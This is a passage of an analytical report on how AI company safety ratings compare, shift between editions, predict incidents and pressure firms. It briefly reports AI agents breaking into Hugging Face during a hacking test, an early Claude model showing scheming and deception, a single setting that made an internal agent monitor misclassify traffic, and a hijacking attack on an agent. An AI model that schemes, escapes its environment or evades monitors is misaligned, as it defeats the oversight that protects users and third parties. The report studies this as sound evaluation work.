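For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time. These results may not be typical, since people are more likely to repeat a test when they care about the model or doubt the first score. Even so, they are a good reason not to read much into small differences between companies that tested themselves.

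The Evaluation Cards project combines these records in a public tool that flags missing settings, shows who reported each score and warns when set-ups differ. It would show that one company had used 477 problems and another 500, if both had disclosed it. Companies can still leave fields blank, but a rater who sees the flags could ask for the missing settings before comparing two scores.

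## Do different ratings agree, and how far do rankings depend on the rater's choices?

Raters of AI companies combine test results with evidence about policies and conduct, so they can easily disagree. If they all measured the same thing well, their rankings would still match.

### Two ratings from the same day

On 17 July 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published new ratings. SaferAI rated only safety frameworks, while the institute's panel graded six domains. Five companies appeared in both.

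| Company | SaferAI total | SaferAI, risk identification | SaferAI, risk governance | Institute, overall score | Institute, Safety Frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 28% | 48% | 2.64 | C |
| OpenAI | 33% | 27% | 38% | 2.10 | C |
| Meta | 22% | 33% | 15% | 1.06 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 17% | 16% | 1.76 | D+ |
| xAI | 18% | 5% | 23% | 1.23 | D+ |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, as the institute noted in its newsletter. They disagreed about Meta, which SaferAI ranked third and the institute ranked last of the five.

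Across five companies, the raters ordered eight of the ten pairs the same way. Two random rankings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that the raters were measuring the same thing. The result depends on which companies are compared. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek had no published frameworks for SaferAI to mark, and both failed the institute's index. If they were counted as joint last in SaferAI's ranking, the raters would agree on 18 of 21 pairs.

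The two ratings weren't independent. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI carried out the analysis for the institute's Safety Frameworks domain. The grades in that domain are consistent with SaferAI's totals, with a C for the two leaders and a D+ for the other three. But the institute would rank the five companies in the same order without that domain, so it doesn't explain why the raters agreed on the leaders. Both raters could still miss the same problems, since they rely mainly on what companies publish.

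Meta ranked low in the index mostly because of matters that a safety framework doesn't cover. Meta trailed xAI in Governance and Accountability (D- against C-), which at the time included lobbying and whistleblowing, and in Information Sharing (D against C+).

Meta's high ranking from SaferAI also depended on its score for identifying risks. Meta did best of the five in that category, according to detailed scores published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), but worst on governance, according to a companion table (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If SaferAI had left out risk identification, Meta would have fallen from third to fifth.

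Both raters published again in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues again ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, well ahead of G42, which came third with 24%, so Google DeepMind can't have scored more than 24%. Yet the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+, the same grade it gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The raters may have read different versions of Google DeepMind's framework, or the panel may have valued different things in it.

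By July 2026, the panel's grades for frameworks put Anthropic highest, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI's order a year earlier was the same, except that Meta ranked above Google DeepMind. SaferAI has since updated its scores, so the older ranking is only a rough benchmark.

The agreement about first place also depends on a narrow lead in SaferAI's ratings. In July 2025, one of the 65 criteria, on whether a framework covers the risks described in the research literature, made up 5% of the total. OpenAI got 50% on it, and the next mark up, 75%, would have added 1.25 points to its total. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point in December, so if the weights hadn't changed, one more generous mark on a criterion like that could have put OpenAI first.

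### Why raters disagree

Researchers have studied this problem more thoroughly in the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that many investors use to assess companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters. Correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

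The study divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Raters assessed the same attribute but reached different results, for example because they used different data.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One rater covered an attribute, such as lobbying, that another left out.
- Weights accounted for 6%. Raters gave the same attributes different importance.

Nobody could do this calculation reliably for AI ratings yet, because too few raters exist and too few companies are covered by all of them. But the same three categories help explain particular disagreements.

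Meta's position in July 2025 depended mainly on what each rater assessed. SaferAI looked at one kind of document, while the institute also looked at how the company behaved and what else it published.

The two raters' disagreement over Google DeepMind's framework in December 2025 looks more like one about measurement, since the institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators for that domain. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. The institute's panel ranked them the other way round that month, giving Google DeepMind a B and xAI a C+. Scope again explains part of the difference, because the institute's domain also covered matters such as whether a company publishes its system prompts. But both raters put xAI well ahead of Meta, which scored zero from AI Lab Watch. This lends some support to the institute's ranking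 Meta lower than SaferAI did.

Berg and his co-authors also found a "rater effect", in which a rater with a good opinion of a company overall tended to mark it generously on individual attributes. The same could easily happen on the institute's panel, where a panellist who trusts Anthropic may read an ambiguous safety test more kindly when Anthropic ran it. If the institute published its confidential individual grades under pseudonyms, outsiders could check whether panellists who were generous to a company in one domain were also generous to it in others.

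### Changing the weights in the 2026 index

The institute gives its six domains equal weight. To see how much its ranking depends on that choice, one can recalculate it in twelve tests, dropping a different domain in each of the first six and counting a different domain twice in each of the other six.

The Future of Life Institute's results table gives domain results as letters, but each letter covers only a narrow range of scores. If the institute rounds down, as it seems to, a C+ means at least 2.3 and less than 2.7. The overall scores are more precise, and combining them with the letters shows which changes in rank are possible.

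For example, OpenAI would stay ahead of Google DeepMind even if Safety Frameworks didn't count. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 means that its six domain scores add up to about 13.68. Without its C+ for Safety Frameworks, the other five average between 2.20 and 2.28, depending on where in the C+ band that score lies. Google DeepMind's scores add up to about 12.06, and without its C the other five average between 1.95 and 2.01.

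The top four companies keep their places in all twelve tests, and the gap between adjacent companies never falls below about 0.17. Some of these positions would hold under much bigger changes. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in every domain, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. OpenAI beats Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, and it could come first only if that domain carried more than half of the total weight.

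Lower down, the order is much less secure:

| Change to the weights | What happens below fourth place |
|---|---|
| Governance and Accountability counts twice | Alibaba Cloud almost certainly passes Z.ai |
| Current Harms doesn't count | xAI may pass both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral may pass DeepSeek |
| Safety Frameworks doesn't count | DeepSeek may pass xAI |
| Any of the other nine changes | Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud can swap places |

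Governance is the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received different letter grades. Counting it twice would give Z.ai a score between 0.75 and 0.85 and Alibaba Cloud a score between 0.85 and 0.89. So the institute's ranking of these two depends on a weighting it could reasonably have set differently.

xAI's position depends heavily on Current Harms, which it failed. Without that domain, xAI would rise from seventh to fifth if its score there was below about 0.3. It may well have been that low, given that reviewers criticised the company for reported mass generation of sexual images of children. A reader who cares only about catastrophic risks from future models might therefore put xAI above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although all three failed Existential Safety.

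Weights matter little at the top of the ranking because the leading companies do better in almost every area. They matter more when a company is strong in one area and weak in another, as Meta was in SaferAI's rating. The twelve tests can't show how the ranking would have changed if panellists had weighted the indicators within a domain differently, or if the institute had added a domain on, say, protecting model weights from theft.

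### Comparing one edition with the next

When a rater improves its method, its old and new scores become harder to compare. The institute's index had 33 indicators in July 2025, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. Between the July and December 2025 editions, the institute dropped two security tests, added four indicators and moved the lobbying indicator from Governance to Information Sharing.

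Moving an indicator from one domain to another can change a company's grades in both, even if the company does nothing. Reviewers of the 2026 edition described both Google DeepMind and Meta as hostile to safety regulation. If the panel already took that view in 2025, moving the lobbying indicator from Governance to Information Sharing should have raised both companies' Governance grades and lowered their Information Sharing grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind did rise from a D to a C- in Governance and fall from a B to a C in Information Sharing, while Meta rose from a D- to a D in Governance and fell from a D to a D- in Information Sharing. Other things also changed between the editions, so the move may explain only part of these differences.

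The two new indicators in Current Harms probably weren't the main reason that most overall scores fell between the last two editions. Of the eight companies in both editions, four rose in that domain, two stayed level and two fell. OpenAI's grade in the domain rose from a C- to a C, while its overall grade fell from a C+ to a C on a drop of only 0.03. If all nine indicators in the domain count equally, the two new ones carry about 4% of the overall score, so an F on both would have lowered a C-grade company's overall score by about 0.07.

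OpenAI's largest drop was in Risk Assessment, where its grade fell from a B to a C+. A B requires at least 3.0, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the new score as 2.54, so this domain alone lowered OpenAI's overall score by at least 0.08. Its other five domains together must have improved. Five of the other seven companies also fell in Risk Assessment.

The six indicators in that domain kept their names, but the institute changed how it assesses outside testing, which they cover. Its 2026 survey asked companies to describe their financial and other ties to outside testers, so that reviewers could judge the testers' independence separately. Reviewers then pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers. A panel that examines independence more closely could give the same testing a lower grade than before. OpenAI's testing may also have got worse, but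 a fall of 0.03 in its overall score is no reason to think that the company became less safe.

Missing evidence also makes changes in grades hard to interpret. In 2026, xAI didn't answer the survey for the first time since the index began, and it fell from a D to an F in Governance and from a C to a D in Information Sharing. Its failure to answer may not be the reason, because Z.ai did answer and still fell from a D to an F and from a C- to a D in the same two domains. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell in both as well. The four companies may all have got worse in seven months, but their grades would also have fallen if the panel had become stricter about thin evidence.

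Ranks can mislead even more than grades. The institute's headline findings included xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place. DeepSeek lost slightly more points (0.55 against xAI's 0.52) but dropped only from seventh to eighth. In December 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a small change in score could easily move a company in that group several places.

SaferAI also changed its method between ratings. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that in its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI gave six companies scores out of five for how they looked for flaws in their models, modelled threats and reduced risk. By July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it was marking published frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than they had the first time,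 and Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI. Those falls could reflect weaker frameworks, tougher criteria or both.

xAI's score rose from zero to 18% after it wrote a draft framework, which gave SaferAI something new to assess. Meta's score rose from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), while the scores of at least two other companies fell. These falls make it less likely that SaferAI had simply become more lenient.

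The next revision gives a rough idea of how much SaferAI's marks vary. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic went from 28% to 26% on identifying risks and from 48% to 49% on governance. If SaferAI marked the same version of the framework both times, those changes came from the marking, and differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful. Meta's eight-point rise is much larger.

Companies could help by explaining the revisions to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks whose commitments had become vaguer or weaker. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

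Raters sometimes change their criteria for good reasons. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter to ensure that companies' disclosures were useful. Preserving a trend isn't worth keeping a poor indicator. Instead, a rater can score a few companies under both the old and the new criteria in the year of the change. If their scores are eight points lower under the new criteria, readers can attribute roughly that much of any drop from earlier years to the change in criteria.

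### Do grades predict anything?

A safety rating would be more convincing if companies with good grades went on to have fewer serious incidents, but the events of summer 2026 seem to suggest the opposite. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and in July, agents at OpenAI, which ranked second in the index, broke into Hugging Face. METR has also been looking into similar incidents at Anthropic, which ranked first.

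But this is very weak evidence against the grades. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking skills, so only companies that run such tests could have this kind of accident. The agents also had to be capable enough to break in, and the companies at the top of the index build some of the most capable models.

Companies also differ in how many of their incidents they notice and report. Suppose Kestrel has four serious incidents in a year, notices three and reports all three, while Linnet has ten, notices two and reports one. Kestrel looks three times as dangerous, although it has fewer than half as many incidents. The index gives credit for reporting serious incidents, so companies with high grades could report more incidents even if they have fewer.

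For the same reason, no one can cite the breaches in the index's favour. Openness about an incident is a good sign, but a company with excellent safeguards would have prevented the incident. Silence from Mistral or DeepSeek also doesn't show that they hid incidents.

The institute's written findings were more informative than its grades. In them, it warned that companies, including OpenAI, were neglecting the risks of using models internally before release. Unlike a C grade, this warning identified the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face happened, though it didn't predict the attack itself.

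Harms that come to light without the company's help are a fairer test of its grade. xAI failed Current Harms in December 2025, and the next edition's reviewers criticised it for what its chatbot, Grok, had reportedly generated, which fits the earlier grade. But the same reviewers cited lawsuits over suicides and self-harm against OpenAI and Google, whose grades were much better. OpenAI and Google have so many users that they would face more lawsuits than a small company even if their products were equally safe, so a fair comparison would have to count harms per user.

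Since 2026, the index has counted major safety incidents towards the grade. This is reasonable for a safety rating, but it means that grades now partly reflect past incidents. A study of whether grades predict incidents would therefore have to fix the grades first and count only later incidents.

A test of whether grades predict later incidents would also have very few companies to work with. With nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding more editions would help less than it might seem, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in each of the last three editions.

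## Which approach puts more pressure on companies to improve?

A rating can be useful even if it doesn't predict incidents. If a company tests its models more carefully because it wants a better grade, or because a reviewer found a fault, the public benefits.

### How ratings could change behaviour

A standardised scorecard puts pressure on a company mainly through people outside its management. Customers can choose another supplier, job applicants can choose another employer, and legislators can cite poor grades when they argue for a new law. Executives may also dislike coming last. This pressure depends on people reading the results and acting on them.

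Customers seem to matter most when they are businesses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the three highest scorers, IBM (95 out of 100), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests. But Amazon is in the same group and scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness.

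Two newer ratings also target people choosing between models. Artificial Analysis wants its Safety Index to inform users and decision-makers, and Zico Kolter of Gray Swan hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top", iAfrica reports. Both ratings came out in December 2026, so it's too early to look for effects.

There is some evidence that legislators pay attention. Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of their index, in 2023, contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress. They have an interest in claiming this influence, but it is plausible, since Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice.

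Investors may be harder to influence. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement that accused the company of racing toward superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments. The sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The statement doesn't seem to have put many investors off, though they had only a day to react and it was an open letter rather than a rating.

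A tailored assessment can work more directly. If an assessor shows that a particular filter fails, the person responsible for that filter knows what to fix, even if nobody outside the company hears about it. The pressure is greater if management has to respond to the finding in writing, and greater still if the company can't release the model until it has dealt with the problem.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make companies respond to assessment reports. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing each report, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that did not resolve them.

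### What companies did after standardised ratings

Cooperation with the Future of Life Institute's survey has grown. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first, and that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He is well placed to know, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

The participation figures are less impressive than they seem. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition took part in the survey. In July 2026, five of nine did. xAI had dropped out, so at least one of those five had not taken part in December. The four companies at the bottom of the index, which have the most to fix, did not take part.

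Answering also takes little effort and earns credit in the index. It shows that a company cares about its grade or its relationship with the institute, but not that it has changed how it tests or protects its models.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth looks like better evidence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported the December 2025 grades under a Fortune headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta then published a more detailed safety framework, and its grade in that domain rose from a D+ to a C-.

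However, Meta would have come fourth in July even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that. Its score rose to 1.32, but its biggest gain was in Information Sharing, from a D- to a D+, and its Current Harms grade fell from a D+ to a D-. The Future of Life Institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. Those deadlines, rather than the index, could explain Meta's new framework. The other two companies in the headline got worse.

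On whistleblowing policies, a company's response matched the request more closely. The institute's July 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had published its full policy and advised Anthropic to do the same, which Anthropic had done by July 2026. But campaigners were also asking companies for these policies, and OpenAI had published its own only after press reports about its restrictive exit agreements. Seven of the nine companies still hadn't published one in 2026.

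Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the clearest direct effect, because its researchers ask companies for information and publish what they send.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

In 2023, the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024, they asked companies to write reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures account for much of the rise in the average score. Some of the new information was minor, such as confirming that a company didn't use human labour to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

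The index also prompted disclosures in 2025. After seeing their provisional scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. Eight of the thirteen now describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these descriptions.

The 2025 average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, but there are still signs that disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Fewer companies also took part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached wrote a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One that refused said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider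 itself an AI developer.

The results also suggest that reputational pressure has limits. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, all large and well known, ranked in the middle, from fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that's right, a ranking may push big companies to reach a respectable level but not to improve further.

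### The weakened pause pledges

The strongest evidence against rankings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped safety pledges while the Future of Life Institute was rating them. Each had promised to pause development if a model approached a danger threshold, even if competitors did not. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor is less careful. The institute reports that Google DeepMind effectively voided its commitment and that Meta also backslid.

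These companies hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index. Its reviewers severely criticised the retreat, but only Google DeepMind's grade for Safety Frameworks fell between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions. A company can offset the effect of a broken promise on its grade by improving the rest of its framework.

Under this scoring method, even a harsh panel would have had little effect on companies' overall scores, because lowering a company's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter would reduce its overall score by only about 0.17. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38, so it would have stayed first.

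A frontier developer that pauses could lose its lead, so it's not surprising that a slightly lower grade didn't deter anyone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three wanted companies in several countries to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. A ranking can't bring that about, and because it compares rivals with each other, it doesn't reduce what a company would lose by stopping alone.

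### What companies did after outside reviews

Brundage and colleagues point to evidence that outside assessments find problems that developers then fix. The best examples in AI are quite specific.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The center found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes.

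Anthropic also gave US and UK government testers access to its safeguards. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how one attack the testers found led the company to restructure those safeguards instead of just blocking the attack.

Outside reviewers can also assess a model before its release. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) reports this advice. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, but it had seen similar problems in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

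In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor AI agents working inside Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

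A review can find a flaw without getting it fixed, and most of what the public knows about fixes comes from the companies, which have more reason to describe the problems they solved in a day than the advice they ignored. The documented fixes also required fairly little sacrifice, and none of these reviews led a company to give up a model it wanted to sell.

None of this evidence for either approach isolates the effect of a rating. Companies were also responding to new laws, press coverage, lawsuits, their own incidents and each other. A better study would compare companies that a rater starts to cover with similar companies that it doesn't. The institute's decision to add Mistral in July 2026 offers a chance to do this, but a single company can't show much.

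### Evidence from other industries

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied a much larger sample of several hundred American companies, using data on toxic emissions that factories report to the government. KLD, which rated companies for socially responsible investors, had expanded its coverage, so some companies received an environmental rating for the first time. Those rated poorly then cut their emissions more than other companies did. The response was strongest where improvement was cheap or where the company stood to gain more from it.

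This study is encouraging because it measures emissions, not just what companies said about them. Still, a company that gets a poor rating may already have been planning to improve, and emissions are easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is more mixed. From 1998, many cities in Los Angeles County required restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The paper also estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

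That last result hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. Illness then fell even in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but there is no longer good evidence that the grades reduced illness. An AI rating could likewise lead to better scores without reducing harm.

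Car safety is a more hopeful case. Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme backed by governments and motoring and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997. The Rover 100, a small car whose design dated from 1980, got one star out of four for protecting adults. By Euro NCAP's own account, carmakers attacked the tests as so severe that no car could ever earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four that July. Rover stopped making the 100 before the end of the year, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a rating Euro NCAP had since added.

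The star ratings are also linked to the risk of serious injury in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared cars that had hit each other on Swedish roads. The risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in those with two stars or no rating, though minor injuries were about as common in both groups. Some of the improvement in cars would have happened anyway, since European crash-test laws were also getting stricter.

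Euro NCAP had advantages that AI raters lack. It could buy a car and crash it without the maker's permission, and consumers could easily choose another car of about the same size and price. An AI rater can also buy access to a model, but that access doesn't show how the company uses the model internally.

American law schools show what can happen when organisations take a ranking very seriously. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) studied how the schools responded to the annual ranking by the magazine U.S. News. The research relied largely on interviews, more than 200 of them by the time of the two sociologists' 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and spent heavily on brochures for the academics who filled in the magazine's reputation survey. Interviews can't show how much of this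 the ranking caused, but many administrators said they made these decisions with the ranking in mind.

The law schools also show that a rater can keep ranking institutions that boycott it. In late 2022, Yale, which had always ranked first, stopped giving U.S. News its data, and Harvard and many others followed. The magazine ranked them anyway, using public records and giving the reputation survey less weight. The institute can likewise keep grading xAI from public information, but it will have less of it, because AI companies publish much less than law schools have to.

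### Gaming a scorecard

A scorecard encourages companies to work on whatever it counts, and sometimes the easiest way to raise a score makes things worse. The best-known example is from heart surgery, where New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patient death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare these two states with the rest of the country, before and after they began publishing the rates.

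Surgeons could lower their death rates by operating better or by avoiding the sickest patients. After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that surgeons were turning sicker ones away. Hospitals spent more, and outcomes got worse overall, particularly for the sickest patients. In a separate survey of Pennsylvania doctors (Schneider and Epstein, 1996, *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed.

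Part of the remedy is to change which cases are counted. Dranove and his co-authors measured outcomes for everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so a hospital couldn't improve that figure by refusing to operate. A rater of AI companies could cover every model above a certain capability level, not just the public flagship. It would need a company's help, though, to find out about models used only internally.

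Some law schools also moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the U.S. News ranking left out. U.S. News later closed this gap by counting part-time students too. Other schools gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise their employment figures.

AI companies have several easy ways to raise a score:

- **Sign something.** Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute gave them some credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". A rater could withhold the credit until the company shows what it did as a result.
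- **Disclose something useless.** Earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave a point to companies that described their models' abilities in very broad terms, such as "text generation". The 2025 edition asks which abilities the company deliberately trained for.
- **Practise on the test.** A model can do well on a public safety benchmark if its training data included the questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Private questions that change regularly would help.
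- **Refuse everything.** A model that turns down every request will also turn down every dangerous one. Artificial Analysis guards against this by testing harmless requests as well.

Some work done for a score is worthwhile. A company that writes its first whistleblowing policy only to raise its grade still has a policy that staff can use. The problem is worse when the company diverts effort from important work that nobody scores, such as securing its model weights, or when it uses a good grade in its marketing. One of the institute's reviewers accused companies of promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal.

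### Shopping for an assessor

Tailored assessments are harder to game than standardised scorecards because the company doesn't know exactly what the assessor will ask. But the company can often choose the assessor, and may choose a lenient one.

Credit ratings are the standard warning against letting companies pay for their own ratings. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the agencies that rated bonds. Moody's started to charge bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the issuer was weaker, as one would expect if the money had influenced the ratings.

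An AI company has more ways than a bond issuer to shop for a favourable result. Besides choosing the assessor, it can offer a topic on which it expects to do well or refuse access to evidence that might count against it. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, intended to make companies more comfortable, that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. Such clauses would be a mistake unless the assessor could announce the withdrawal, because a company could otherwise start several assessments and finish only the flattering one.

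Money can influence assessors even if the company doesn't pay them directly. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, and that researchers hesitate to criticise the company in case they lose grants or jobs. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which have become much more valuable. The center was campaigning against Anthropic when it wrote this, and "roughly the only" is probably an exaggeration. But the concern is reasonable, and a ban on direct payment wouldn't address it.

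The best evidence on remedies comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to have private auditors measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Plants ordinarily chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported pollution as just within the legal limit when it was actually above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also repeated some of the auditors' measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accuracy.

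Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants also cut their pollution. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. But better assessments reduced the harm itself in a randomised experiment, which is much stronger evidence than there is for AI ratings.

Copying the whole system would be difficult in AI, because random assignment needs a large pool of qualified assessors and a handful of groups do most of this work. A central fund, repeat checks and cooling-off periods would be easier to set up. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to stop trade secrets from reaching competitors. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would make an AI assessor less likely to go easy on a company in the hope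 of soon working there.

Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information, and the assessor to state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. These disclosures would make it easier for readers to notice when a company had chosen a friendly assessor, though they would not stop it from doing so.

### Leaders and laggards

Tailored assessments probably put more useful pressure on the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI give assessors access, have staff who can act on technical findings, and have fixed specific faults after outsiders found them. A ranking gives them less to respond to, because they already lead and an engineer can't work out from a C+ what to change. The pressure from a tailored assessment depends on precise findings, a senior person having to respond to them, and publication, since a company can ignore an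 expensive recommendation that nobody else has seen.

Rankings can still influence the leading companies when those companies are close together and the improvement is easy to make, as with whistleblowing policies. Rankings could add more pressure if breaking a promise had visible consequences. For example, a rater could cap the Safety Frameworks grade of any company that had weakened a major commitment without good reason.

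A voluntary tailored assessment puts almost no pressure on the laggards, because they can decline it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a voluntary system exposes well-meaning companies to bad publicity and legal trouble while protecting those that stay out. A scorecard at least covers companies that refuse to cooperate. Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that it should work best on poor performers that can improve cheaply, which includes most of the bottom half of the index. Writing a first safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

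Yet DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no framework in July 2026, and xAI had stopped answering the survey. A company may not make even easy improvements if nobody it depends on cares about its grade. Chinese developers look mainly to their own regulators, and Mistral disputes the index's approach. A bad grade would matter more to these companies if large customers refused to buy from suppliers below a certain standard, or if the law set a minimum. Model tests may also put more pressure on these companies than company grades do, since a rater can run them without permission and a customer can switch to a safer model.

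Neither approach has made a leading company accept a large cost that its rivals could avoid. OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development in 2026, at what it called "great cost", but that was after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

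## Can an assessment be comparable and tailored at once?

A scorecard can cover companies that refuse to cooperate, and a tailored assessment can find faults that engineers can fix. Some designs try to get both benefits by standardising one part of an assessment and leaving the rest to the assessor. The choice of which part to standardise determines what readers can compare.

### A common scale of confidence

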